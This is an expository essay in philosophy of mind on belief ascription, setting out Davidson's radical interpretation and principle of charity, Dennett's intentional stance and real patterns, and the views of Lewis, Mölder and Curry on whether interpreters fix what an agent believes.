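# Belief Ascription and Intelligibility: Do Observers Fix What an Agent Believes?

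## Two questions about belief ascriptions

In philosophy of mind, to believe something is to take it to be true. A belief need not be important, uncertain or on one's mind at the time. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A *belief ascription*, or belief report, is a statement or judgement that an agent believes something. People routinely ascribe beliefs to other people and to animals such as dogs, and they usually choose ascriptions that make sense of what the agent says and does.

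Philosophers disagree about what that habit shows. Some regard it as a way of finding out about states that people are in whether or not anyone interprets them. Others, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that having beliefs consists in being interpretable in this way.

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) gives the example of Sydney, who walks to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it and wants one. This explanation cites two mental states, a belief and a desire. Philosophers call both of them *propositional attitudes*, which are states directed at a proposition, and a proposition is what a sentence expresses. The same proposition can be the object of different attitudes. Sydney might believe that there is beer in the fridge, merely hope so, or (having promised to give up drinking) fear it, and she would act differently in each case. The everyday practice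 of explaining and predicting what people do by their beliefs, desires and intentions is called *folk psychology*.

Now suppose that Sydney's flatmate, watching her, says "She thinks there's beer in there." How does he know? And if he is right, what makes him right? In *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, Speaks (2003) distinguishes saying which beliefs an agent has from saying what it is for an agent to have a belief, and he thinks the difference is too obvious to need much discussion. It is obvious in the abstract, but in practice it is easy to treat an answer to the first question about the flatmate as an answer to the second, because the same phrase, "the reading that makes best sense of her", seems to fit both.

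### Three claims about making sense

The flatmate has no access to Sydney's thoughts. He rejects the hypothesis that she thinks the fridge is the way out to the street, because nothing else she does would fit it, and concludes that she thinks there is beer in it. He is following what we can call the *evidence rule*: we find out what people believe by looking for an interpretation that makes sense of them. This is hard to dispute as a rough description of much everyday practice.

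The *conceptual claim* is stronger. It concerns the concept of belief and would hold even if nobody ever tried to find out what anyone believed. On this claim, a state counts as a belief only if it could make sense of its holder by combining with suitable desires and other beliefs to give her a reason for something she does, says or concludes. If a state of Sydney's could have no bearing on any of these, it would not be a belief.

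The *constitution claim*, which is stronger still, is that interpretation fixes what an agent believes and does not merely reveal it. If this is true, a sufficiently good interpreter of Sydney is more like an umpire than a doctor reading a thermometer. A patient has a temperature whether or not anyone takes it, but a batsman is out because an umpire rules him out, or because a competent umpire would.

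The evidence rule can be true while both of the stronger claims are false. Imagine a species whose members carry inner records of what they have seen, and suppose that for them, believing something just is having such a record, formed in the normal way. Lineages whose records guided them badly have mostly died out, so an observer who looks for sensible interpretations of these creatures will nearly always be right. Now suppose a small stroke permanently cuts off one of a creature's records from its speech, movement and inference. The creature still has the record, so by supposition it still has the belief, but that belief can no longer help anyone make sense of what the creature says, does or infers. The conceptual claim therefore fails for this species. The constitution claim also fails, because the record existed before anyone looked and remains whatever an interpreter concludes.

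A defender of the conceptual claim will deny that the stranded record is a belief, and she may be right. But to justify this she needs an argument about what belief is, which the success of the method does not provide.

Byrne's *Interpretivism* describes a more ordinary case. A walker, alone in a forest and absorbed in thinking about philosophy, glimpses a motionless rabbit in tall grass and recognizes it as a rabbit. She gives no sign of having seen it and forgets it by the end of the walk. For that moment, she certainly believes that there is a rabbit ahead. Yet an interpreter who goes by her actual movements has no grounds for saying so, because she moves exactly as she would if she had not noticed the rabbit. If that interpreter's verdict fixed her beliefs, she would not have this one.

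The rabbit belief satisfies the conceptual claim. If the walker had met a hunter a minute later, and had been helpful and not fond of rabbits, she would have reported the sighting, and the belief would have explained her report. The evidence rule also survives, because there was no evidence to apply it to. The case counts against only the constitution claim, and only the version that limits the interpreter to actual behaviour. An interpreter who also knew what the walker would have said to the hunter might do better, but Byrne doubts that interpretationists are entitled to give the interpreter that knowledge, since ordinary observers and visiting anthropologists have nothing like it.

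The conceptual claim doesn't entail the constitution claim either. Many philosophers are functionalists, who identify mental states by their typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists one such effect of belief, which is that someone who believes an action would bring about a result, wants that result, and has no overriding contrary desire will typically form the intention to act. If a role of this kind is part of what makes a state a belief, then every belief is the sort of thing that can make sense of its holder, and explaining why doesn't require an interpreter. Similarly, something must be able to open some lock to count as a key, but it doesn't become a key because a locksmith thinks it is one.

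In the other direction, the constitution claim implies the conceptual claim if we add a premise, that the interpreter whose verdict counts always looks for readings that make sense. No belief could then be impossible to make sense of. The premise is needed because an interpreter who tossed coins might fix all sorts of senseless beliefs. Interpretationists do supply it, so the two claims usually appear together, which is one reason people conflate them.

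Another reason is that all three claims recommend much the same conduct, which is to ascribe a belief only if doing so helps make sense of the agent. This rule is the *intelligibility constraint*. Somebody who accepts only the evidence rule will treat it as good advice with exceptions, such as the stranded record. Somebody who accepts the conceptual claim will add that an ascription must be false if it could not make sense of the agent in any circumstances. In ordinary cases, though, both will ascribe the same beliefs to the same people, so watching how people ascribe beliefs cannot by itself show which of them is right.

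### Matching and fixing

The constitution claim also does not follow from a perfect match between an interpreter's ascriptions and an agent's beliefs. Suppose that, necessarily, a perfectly informed interpreter would ascribe to Sydney all and only the beliefs she has. That might be because the interpreter always recognizes what Sydney believes, or because the interpreter's verdict makes it the case that Sydney has those beliefs.

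Speaks brings out the general point with a compass. One thing is east of another if and only if the other is west of it:

*x* is to the east of *y* ≡ *y* is to the west of *x*

The equivalence holds in every possible situation, but it does not explain what being to the east consists in. For one class of facts to constitute another, the first must also be prior, meaning that it explains the second and not the reverse. A constitution claim about belief therefore needs both an exact match between belief and interpretation and a reason to treat interpretation as prior.

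Byrne is careful about this in stating the view he attacks. His formula is a biconditional:

*x* believes that *p* if and only if an appropriately informed ideal interpreter, if there were one, would be disposed to ascribe to *x* the belief that *p*.

He takes interpretationists like Davidson and Dennett to hold that every instance of the formula can be known without observation. But he denies that the formula specifies what constitutes belief. Neither side of it is more basic than the other, and it presupposes facts about belief because the interpreter's judgements about *x*, on the right-hand side, are themselves beliefs. So one could accept the formula and reject the constitution claim. But anyone who accepts the constitution claim for this particular interpreter should also accept the formula, since her verdicts would have to match the facts about belief if they fixed those facts.

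### Who is the observer?

W. V. O. Quine brought the observer into the subject in *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagined a linguist translating a wholly unknown language, a task he called *radical translation*. She hears a speaker say "Gavagai" as a rabbit goes by, and tries the word out in other situations to see whether he assents or dissents. His responses fit both "rabbit" and "undetached part of a rabbit", since the one is never present without the other. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains, Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, rather than a fact that the linguist cannot discover. His student Davidson changed the task from translating sentences to interpreting speakers, which made it central to ask what the speaker believes.

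The observer in Quine's story is a linguist, but it is less clear who the observer is in the constitution claim, or whether the claim needs one. Byrne has a way of testing this. Suppose, absurdly, that believing that snow is white were by definition a matter of being disposed to produce the words "snow is white". We could add to this theory an interpreter who knows everyone's dispositions, knows the definition, and announces who believes what, but removing her would leave the theory unchanged. So it is worth asking who the observer is in each version of the constitution claim, and what that version would lose without her.

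One answer is an *ideal interpreter*, an imagined observer who has all the relevant evidence and makes no errors of attention or reasoning. For the claim to have content, she must work out what the subject believes rather than know it from the start. Byrne finds two such figures in the literature. Dennett's is a perfected ordinary observer, who predicts the subject's behavior by treating the subject as a rational agent (the *intentional stance*). Davidson's starts with no knowledge of the subject's language or beliefs (*radical interpretation*) and assumes that the subject is largely right (the *principle of charity*).

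An ideal interpreter may be so much more capable than we are that her verdicts have little to do with the ascriptions people make. The Estonian philosopher Bruno Mölder therefore looks to the shared standards of a community. His view, as restated in *Belief*, is that people have the beliefs that are *canonically* ascribable to them. A canonical ascription draws together information about a person's behaviour, surroundings, background and other mental states, makes it cohere by the principles of folk psychology, and would need no revision if somebody made it. Nobody has to make the ascription, but a competent member of the community could. In *Mind Re-ascribed* (2017), Mölder argued against defining this standard through an ideal interpreter. Nor does one person's whimsical ascription determine what someone believes.

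In *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, Curry (2021) takes the observer to be an actual individual. He holds that each of us carries a working model of what someone with a given belief is like, and that the details differ between cultures and perhaps from person to person. To have the belief is to fit such a model well enough. An observer can still misjudge whether someone fits her own model. In Curry's example, George, who is not a vegetarian, refuses meat in front of his new boss, Nadia, and denounces factory farming to impress her. Nadia concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. But her model of such a believer includes refusing burgers when alone and meaning what one says about farms. George does neither, so Nadia is mistaken by the standard of her own model.

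The remaining answer is that there is no observer. A scatter of points on a graph has a line of best fit whether or not anyone draws it. Similarly, a theory that assigns beliefs and desires to Sydney may fit the facts about her better than any rival, even if no one ever holds it, and her beliefs may be whatever that theory assigns. This is David Lewis's position. Byrne quotes him as setting aside how we could find out a man's beliefs and asking instead, "how do the facts determine these facts?"

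*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* gives a reason for moving in Lewis's direction. If creatures were as much like us as possible but had the eyes of bees, we would not deny them beliefs about ultraviolet colours just because our unaided eyes cannot detect ultraviolet light. We would use our knowledge of optics. Once an interpreter may use knowledge of that kind, it is hard to find a principled reason to exclude any possible evidence. But an interpreter without limits begins to look idle in Byrne's sense, because it is the theory she would arrive at that determines what the agent believes.

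Dennett is hard to place for this reason. In a formula that Byrne quotes, to believe something is for it to occur as a belief in the best (most predictive) interpretation of a system. The formula mentions an interpretation but no interpreter, so its wording alone would suit Lewis, although Byrne takes the interpreter to be indispensable to Dennett.

On the *belief-first view*, which is opposed to all four answers, beliefs are states or dispositions that an agent has independently of any actual or possible ascription. The view has two main forms. Representationalists such as Jerry Fodor hold that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge if she has an inner representation of it that plays the right causal role, for instance in planning and inference. Dispositionalists hold that she believes it if she is disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of that belief, for example to go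 to the fridge when she wants a beer and to be surprised if she finds none.

| Who interprets? | What Sydney's belief about the beer consists in | Who holds this |
|---|---|---|
| An ideal interpreter | A perfectly placed observer would ascribe it to her | Davidson; Dennett, as Byrne reads him |
| A community | Its shared standards make it canonically ascribable to her | Mölder |
| An actual individual | She fits someone's working model of a person who believes it | Curry |
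| Nobody | The best-fitting theory of her assigns it to her | Lewis; Dennett, on another reading |
| No interpretation needed (belief-first view) | She has the right inner representation, or the right dispositions | Fodor and other representationalists; dispositionalists |

The positions in the last two rows are closer than the table suggests. Lewis and a belief-first philosopher can agree that the facts about Sydney settle what she believes, whether or not any observer exists. They differ over the order of explanation. The belief-first philosopher holds that the best theory of Sydney is correct because it describes beliefs she already has, while Lewis holds that having those beliefs consists in the theory's fitting her. Dispositionalism is also close to Curry's view. Curry agrees that believing involves a pattern of dispositions, but holds that the pattern amounts to a belief only in relation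 to somebody's model.

Philosophers use the labels in this literature inconsistently. Byrne reserves "interpretivism" for the claim that it is a priori that a human-like ideal interpreter's verdicts match the facts, and he says that Lewis is not an interpretivist. Dennett once used "interpretationism" for a relativist view that he did not hold, on which asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether someone has style or talent. William Child used the same word for a view close to Byrne's "interpretivism", while Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used "interpretivism" for the much vaguer thesis that ascribing content involves some interpretation. Mandelbaum and Ballarini group Davidson and Dennett with the dispositionalists as "superficialists", because none of them requires a particular kind of inner representation.

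"Interpretationism" here means the family of views on which to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term in this wide sense, listing Davidson, Dennett, Lewis, Mölder and Curry as interpretationists. In Lewis's case, "interpretable" means only that the best theory assigns the belief. Byrne's narrower thesis, that we can know without observation that belief and our best judgement about it coincide, is called *judgement-dependence*.

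## Davidson: to have beliefs is to be open to rational interpretation

Donald Davidson (1917–2003) thought that we could learn something about what beliefs are by examining how we find out what people believe. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973) and *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), he worked out how a radical interpreter, who starts out knowing neither what speakers mean nor what they believe, would have to proceed. She has to assume certain things about the speakers before she can learn anything else about them. Davidson argued that she could never find those assumptions to be generally false, because she would have to rely on them to interpret the evidence against them.

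### Two unknowns in one piece of evidence

In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), Davidson's interpreter starts by detecting that a speaker *holds a sentence true* at a certain time. She can recognise this attitude without knowing which truth the speaker takes the sentence to express. For example, you can often tell that a stranger is sincerely agreeing with a remark in Finnish, even if you know no Finnish. As Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, this attitude already involves meaning, so the interpreter has more evidence than noises and movements. Byrne thinks Davidson's own principles should have made him start with less.

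Her evidence is therefore a collection of records of who held which sentence true, when, and in what circumstances. In Davidson's 1973 example, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, and it is raining near Kurt at noon on Saturday. From many such records she tries to build a theory that states, for every sentence of the language, the conditions under which it is true. For Kurt's sentence the theory should yield:

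"Es regnet", spoken by *x* at time *t*, is true if and only if it is raining near *x* at *t*.

Davidson borrowed this format from the logician Alfred Tarski, who had used it to define truth for formal languages, assuming the notion of translation. Davidson instead took truth for granted and used it to explain meaning.

Kurt's assent depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes. If the interpreter knew either, she could work out the other, but she knows neither. Perhaps the sentence means that it is raining, and Kurt believes that it is. Perhaps it means that it is snowing, and Kurt has mistaken rain for snow. Or it might mean that the harvest will fail, and Kurt is pessimistic enough to believe that it will.

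Davidson compared this with a problem about choice. If Ann prefers a bet on rain to a bet on snow, she may think rain is more likely, or she may want the prize for rain more. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey found a way to separate the two explanations. Suppose Ann prefers cake to tea and cares how a certain coin lands only because of what she wins. If she is indifferent between "cake if heads, tea if tails" and "tea if heads, cake if tails", she must think heads and tails equally likely. An observer can use that coin to measure how much Ann wants various things, and then use those measurements to work out how likely she thinks rain is. The procedure works only if Ann's preferences are consistent. It would fail if she preferred cake to tea, tea to toast and toast to cake.

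Davidson wanted something similar for speech. Amoretti and colleagues quote him as looking for "a method for holding one factor steady" while studying the other.

### How charity finds a mouse

The principle of charity lets Davidson hold belief steady. In *Three Varieties of Knowledge* (1991), he divides the principle in two. The interpreter follows the principle of coherence by looking for a degree of logic in what the speaker thinks. She follows the principle of correspondence by taking him to be responding to the same features of the world that she would respond to in similar circumstances.

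Suppose that a speaker says "raton" when a mouse runs past, and says it again for the next mouse and the one after that. (The example is Davidson's.) So far, "raton" might mean "there is a cat", and the speaker might keep mistaking mice for cats. The principle of correspondence counts against that reading. The interpreter can see that there is a mouse, assumes that the speaker sees it too, and credits him with the belief that there is a mouse. With the belief in place, she can solve for the meaning:

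"Raton", spoken by *x* at time *t*, is true if and only if there is a mouse near *x* at *t*.

She can test this. If a squirrel gets the same response, mice were not the only regular cause of the word, and she needs a wider translation, such as "small furry animal". A realistic mechanical mouse is a harder case. If the speaker says "raton" on seeing it, either his word covers mechanical mice or he has made a mistake. Davidson suggests showing him the mechanism. If he takes the word back, the interpreter has reason to say that he briefly and falsely believed there was a mouse. If he repeats it, she should widen the translation.

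Coherence matters more for small words such as "not". Suppose that whenever the speaker accepts a sentence, he rejects the same sentence with "ba" added, and vice versa. The interpreter will read "ba" as "not", but only because she assumes that he does not generally accept and reject the same thing. In a 1973 passage quoted in O'Brien's *Gullible Yet Intelligible* (2006), Davidson advised interpreters to fit elementary logic on to the new language like a grid, "in one fell swoop".

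Charity allows for mistakes, but Davidson denies that anyone can deal with them one sentence at a time. He mentions a man who knows that guanacos are not llamas, yet regularly says "That's a guanaco" when he sees a llama. If we went only by what prompts the sentence, we would have to say that he means "That's a llama". But he also connects "guanaco" with "camel", "animal" and "domesticated" in more or less the usual way. It is therefore better to say that he means guanaco and cannot tell the two animals apart, because we can then count him right about much else, though wrong about the animal in front of him.

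Davidson admits that there is no useful way to count beliefs, so "mostly right" has to stay a loose phrase. He prefers to say that a belief is presumed true if it coheres with a large body of the person's other beliefs.

### The man with the martini

If charity means maximising the number of true beliefs, it can go wrong even between two speakers of English. In *Reference, Meaning, and Belief* (1973), Richard Grandy describes Paul, who has just arrived at a party and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher." A man in plain view is drinking water from a martini glass, and he is not a philosopher. The only man at the party with a real martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul cannot see him.

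An interpreter who wanted Paul to have as many true beliefs as possible would take him to be thinking of the man in the garden. But Paul has no idea that anyone is in the garden, so it would be a mystery how he came to have that belief. Almost anyone would say instead that Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him. Grandy's principle of humanity explains why. Under that principle, we ascribe to Paul the beliefs we would expect to have in his circumstances, including errors, and we would have made the same mistake about the glass.

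This counts against the slogan "maximise truth" more than against Davidson's view. In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Davidson writes that we interpret so as to make an agent "as intelligible as possible", given what he does and says and where he is, and that we should accept error where we can best explain it. Paul's error is easy to explain. Under the principle of correspondence, as Davidson stated it in 1991, the interpreter also asks what she would be responding to in similar circumstances, which is close to Grandy's own test.

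However, the principle of humanity allows us to ascribe a false belief wherever we would have made the same mistake, so it gives no assurance that people are right about most things. Davidson wanted that assurance, and he thought he could get it from the way beliefs acquire their content.

### From the method to the concept

Someone could accept everything so far and still hold only the evidence rule. But according to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson moves from constraints on a successful radical interpreter to the claim that correct belief ascriptions must be sensitive to norms of coherence and rationality. What justifies that move?

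Part of his answer is holism, the thesis that a belief has its content partly because of its connections with other beliefs. Someone might say he believes there is a mouse in the kitchen, but also say that mice are a kind of weather and that a kitchen is a number. At some point we would stop thinking that he has strange beliefs about mice and start thinking that he has no beliefs about them at all. Davidson makes the same point about words. If a mouse had the right vocal cords, we could train it to say "cheese", but the word would mean nothing when the mouse said it, because it would lack the rich context that gives a word its function.

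The rest of Davidson's answer is that, in the simplest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. What people apply a concept to determines which concept it is, so they do not first form the concept of a mouse and then discover what it applies to. If this is right, the speaker's "raton" beliefs could not all be false beliefs about cats, because nothing would make them beliefs about cats.

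Together these two theses make charity more than an assumption that strangers resemble us. O'Brien explains the idea well, despite thinking that Davidson demands too much consistency from believers. Our conception of having definite thoughts about the world already includes the constraints that charity imposes. We do not start with an independent conception of a thinker and then use charity to narrow down what the thinker has in mind. Somebody who broke these constraints often enough would not be a believer, even a very confused one, because we would have no grounds for saying what he was confused about.

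The speaker and the interpreter might still understand each other by sharing mistakes. To answer this worry, Davidson imagines an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what does or would cause the speaker to assent to any sentence, but who doesn't yet know what he means or believes. She uses the ordinary method, and so she finds him largely right by her standards. Since her standards are correct, he must *be* largely right.

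The argument needs the premise that the interpreter would succeed in interpreting the speaker. Kirk Ludwig points out that a strong enough version of this premise immediately implies that speakers are mostly right about their surroundings, and that anything we cannot recover from behaviour is no part of meaning. Ludwig and his co-author Ernest Lepore accept only that, for any speaker, some speaker in some environment could interpret him correctly. That seems enough to make language public, but it is too weak to support most of what Davidson wanted to say about language and the attitudes.

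### Schroeder's quasars

Davidson thought that these constraints set beliefs apart from everything that physics describes. A physicist has to reason consistently, but she does not have to find electrons rational. An interpreter has to apply her own standards of rationality in building her theory and also find rationality in the person it describes.

Davidson supports this by comparing two explanations. An engineer may say that a wing springs back after bending because it is made of elastic material, and she can replace "elastic" with an account of the material's microstructure without changing the subject. But suppose we say that a man jumped on to a chair because he thought there was a mouse. A description of his neurons might be accurate and complete, but it wouldn't show us why jumping seemed a good idea to him, which is what we wanted to know. Davidson concludes that no strict laws connect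 beliefs with the states that an advanced physics would describe.

Timothy Schroeder was not persuaded that any of this makes belief special. In *Donald Davidson's Theory of Mind is Non-Normative* (2003), he points out that every science has better and worse interpretations. Astronomers can be right or wrong to interpret a radio signal as coming from a quasar, and nobody infers that quasars are normative. Schroeder distinguishes a scheme for sorting things from whatever gives that scheme normative force. Davidson has a scheme, since he sorts believers as mostly rational, but nothing in his theory makes it good to be rational or gives believers a reason to be rational.

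Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, grants this last point for the sake of argument and defends Davidson by arguing that the relevant norm applies to interpreters. Astronomers may follow norms when they study quasars, but an ascription that was not subject to the demand to make someone intelligible would not be an ascription of belief. On Davidson's view, what someone believes depends on how interpreters ought to interpret her, so belief is normative even if believers have no obligation to be rational.

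As an account of Davidson, this is convincing. As an argument for his view, it goes in a circle, because the step from how interpreters ought to interpret someone to what she believes *is* the constitution claim. Without that step, the special aim of belief ascription proves little about belief. A medical diagnosis has to aim at explaining the patient's symptoms, or it would not be a diagnosis, but the infection does not depend on anybody's having that aim. Schroeder's objection therefore leaves standing the conceptual claim that beliefs are the sort of state that can make sense of their holder, and Davidson needs some further argument to get from there to the constitution claim. (Curry does not want the argument for himself, since he goes on to reject any norm of this kind.)

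### Why it takes two

Triangulation comes closest to supplying one. When the speaker says "raton", the mouse is only one link in a long chain of causes. Light bounces off the mouse, a pattern forms on the speaker's retina, and nerves fire. Further back in the chain are the mouse's parents. All of these are there every time he says it. Why is his thought about the mouse, and not about the pattern on his retina?

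Davidson answers that we need a second person to settle which cause a thought is about. The interpreter finds the speaker's responses similar to one another, finds mice similar to one another, and matches the responses with the mice. She and the speaker each have their own retinal pattern, but lines drawn from each of them back along the incoming stimuli cross at the mouse. Davidson calls this *triangulation*, and he thinks that without it there would be no fact about which cause a thought concerned, and so no thought with any content.

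Davidson also needs the triangle to explain how anyone gets the idea of being wrong. Once two creatures have learned to match each other's reactions with things around them, each will expect a mouse when the other says "raton", but sometimes there is no mouse. Such failures give them a chance to distinguish how things seem from how they are. Davidson holds that nobody can have beliefs without grasping that distinction. A sunflower that turns towards a lamp has in a sense made a mistake, but it cannot think that it has made one, so we do not ascribe a belief to it. He argues that creatures can come to grasp the distinction only through communication, and concludes that thought depends on communication.

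For Davidson, reacting together is not enough for belief. He describes monkeys that give different alarm calls for snakes, eagles and lions, and other monkeys that hear the calls and respond appropriately. They form a triangle, but he denies them beliefs because they have no language in which to share judgements about the world.

A course handout from *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003) identifies a gap in the argument about error. The claim that anyone who has the *concept* of belief must grasp that beliefs can be false can be defended, but Davidson needs the much stronger premise that anyone who has *beliefs* must have that concept. A toddler who looks for a toy behind the sofa seems to believe that the toy is there, and it is far from obvious that she must also think that she might be mistaken. Davidson tried to close the gap in *Rational Animals* (1982), but he later conceded that what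 he offered there was nothing like a proof.

### Does Davidson hold the constitution claim?

Byrne thinks one sentence from the 1983 essay settles that Davidson takes belief and ideal interpretation to coincide. Davidson writes that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn", and that the same goes for the speaker's beliefs. He seems to leave no room for beliefs that the interpreter could not find.

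But this shows only that her verdicts match the speaker's beliefs, not which of the two explains the other. Much else in the Davidson collection suggests that the beliefs explain the verdicts. The interpreter of "raton" can go wrong about what regularly prompts the word, and when she gets it right, she is right because mice do prompt it. Davidson calls beliefs states of people that cause, and result from, events inside and outside their bodies. In the introduction he adds that our knowledge of other minds is objective, in the sense that its truth does not depend on anyone's believing it; an umpire's decisions are not objective in that sense.

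Triangulation gives better support to the constitution claim. Davidson writes that when a child learns to talk, the teacher does more than cause the child to have thoughts. A particular cause gives the child's thought its content because teacher and child share that cause, so another person is part of what makes the thought the one it is. But unlike the fully informed interpreter, the teacher is an actual human being with ordinary limitations, who may be long dead by the time the child, now grown up, glimpses a rabbit on a solitary walk. Nobody ever has to judge what that person believes about the rabbit. At most, then, triangulation shows that a creature could not have any beliefs without having communicated with others, not that interpretation fixes each belief one by one.

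Davidson also backed away from the idea that a radical interpreter could always succeed. Jerry Fodor, reviewing the collection *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* in the London Review of Books, takes him to hold that the contents of utterances and thoughts must be available to someone in the radical interpreter's position. Yet in *Radical Interpretation Interpreted* (1994), Davidson denied ever arguing that every language is radically interpretable, and he allowed that someone might have a private code that nobody else could break. The concession is limited, because *Three Varieties of Knowledge* describes a private code as based on a publicly acquired language, and an interpreter could presumably learn most of the code-user's beliefs through that language. But if some of the code-user's thoughts appear only in the code, a radical interpreter may never recover them, and having those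 thoughts cannot then consist in a radical interpreter's being able to recover them.

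## Dennett and Lewis: belief as what the best interpretation assigns

Davidson's interpreter tries to understand someone. Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) began with the more practical aim of predicting what a thing will do next, and he came to think that we believe whatever the most successful predictor would ascribe to us. David Lewis (1941–2001) kept the idea of a best interpretation, but his account does not require an interpreter. Both have to explain what makes one interpretation better than another, because any stretch of behaviour fits many interpretations.

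### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguishes three predictive strategies, or stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. This always works in principle but is rarely practical. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will behave as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its settings, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. This method fails if the clock is broken or full of liquid helium, and we then have to return to the physical stance.

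To take the *intentional stance* toward something is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, we predict that it will act on those desires in light of those beliefs.

Dennett gives some rules for what an agent "ought" to believe and desire. It ought to believe the truths that its experience has made available and that matter to its interests. A woman in a lecture room could easily learn the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but we don't credit her with a belief about it unless she has some reason to care. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may be wrong about something because he believes, correctly, that Jones told him so and that Jones is clever. The default desires include survival, food,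 comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor starts by assuming that the agent draws every consequence of its beliefs and never contradicts itself, then lowers this standard as the case requires.

People predict one another's behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires so habitually that they hardly notice how much this achieves. In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, says that her caller is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and asks the caller to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. Predicting the same thing by physics would require calculating, among much else, that the driver will brake at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision.

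Robert Nozick raised an objection by imagining physicists of this kind, Martians who can predict the whole of Wall Street particle by particle and never need to think of anyone there as believing or wanting anything. He suggested that perhaps we are believers only from the point of view of creatures who can't do the physics. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. When a broker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But he or somebody else could have placed the order with countless other movements and had the same effect on the market. To see what these movements have in common, you have to see them as ways of ordering shares.

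Dennett concludes that a believer is simply a system much of whose behaviour we can reliably predict by taking the intentional stance, and that it believes whatever its most predictive interpretation assigns to it. We can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it would predict the system's behaviour is an objective fact.

This seems to let in too much. A lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we knew already that it would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. But he does not exclude clams or thermostats, and he thinks that they differ from us only in degree. (Whether something could be predictable in this way and have no mind at all is a separate objection.)

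The difference of degree is large, however. Suppose a thermostat has a few beliefs about whether the room is too cold. If we connected it to a water tank instead, we would have to say they were about the water level. Now suppose we add an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to shop around for boiler fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do, and so fewer other ways to interpret its states. Dennett thinks human beings are so richly connected to their surroundings that in practice only one interpretation will do, though others always remain possible in principle. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy: the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions.

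### Patterns in noise

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses printed pictures to defend the objectivity of belief. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so that the picture shows five black bars. The program that printed the pictures also added random noise, much more to some than to others. The bars are obvious in the cleanest picture, but nobody can see them in the noisiest.

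Suppose you want to send someone one of these pictures. Describing it dot by dot takes 900 bits (yes-or-no answers). You could instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. If only nine dots are wrong, you can identify each with ten bits, so the list takes about 90 bits, plus a few more to describe the bars. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a simple list would be longer than the dot-by-dot description, but an efficient code could reduce the total to about 730 bits. If half are wrong, describing the bars doesn't make the message any shorter.

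Dennett proposes that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it." Creatures with different senses might notice patterns that we miss, and we might miss the bars ourselves if somebody gave us the same picture as a string of digits. In his view, beliefs are real in the same way. The intentional stance lets us describe a great deal of behaviour very briefly, with some errors. The pattern is there even if nobody takes the stance, but taking the stance is the only way to see it.

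At least in this paper, Dennett's theory seems to rely little on an interpreter, although Byrne thinks it needs one. Dennett does say that an indiscernible pattern is close to a contradiction, because a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised. But he makes "discernible in principle" precise in terms of the length of a description, and a description can be short even if no one has thought of it.

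The test is lenient, since a short description may connect with the physical facts only indirectly. Millhouse (2021) proposes asking instead how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a large degree, a short program can compute the interpretation. Millhouse argues that this approach keeps the flexibility of Dennett's account but makes it more firmly realist.

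### Two readings of Ella

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones and Brown bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts that he will often be wrong. Brown has noticed some regularity in what Jones regards as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. But he takes longer to calculate each prediction, so Jones places more bets and gets just as rich. Dennett thinks there may be nothing that makes one of them right and the other wrong.

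He then supposes that Jones and Brown are interpreting a woman, Ella. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, and both predict her well over the long run, but they disagree on some important points. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she will not. If she does, Brown seems to have won. But Jones can attribute his failure to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. If each wins some of these disagreements, and neither can use his failures to improve his interpretation, then on Dennett's view there is no further fact about which of them describes what Ella really believes.

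Some interpretations are still better than others. Somebody might insist that Ella did not believe the gun was loaded, because she thought the bullets were chocolates wrapped in foil, and then give a further reason why she thought that. Dennett says we can reject an interpretation that needs defending in this way.

Davidson also accepted that more than one interpretation could be correct, but he compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, on which 32°F and 0°C are the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison makes indeterminacy look too harmless, because Jones and Brown disagree about what Ella will do. But he argues only that a person could have two such interpretations, without describing an actual case, and in *True Believers* he had called the possibility practically negligible for human beings.

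### Prediction and understanding

The example also shows how Dennett's standard differs from Davidson's. Jones has a good betting record, but he has to treat the most important thing Ella ever did as noise. That is a serious fault if we want an interpretation that makes her as intelligible as possible, and being right about her dinners does not make up for it.

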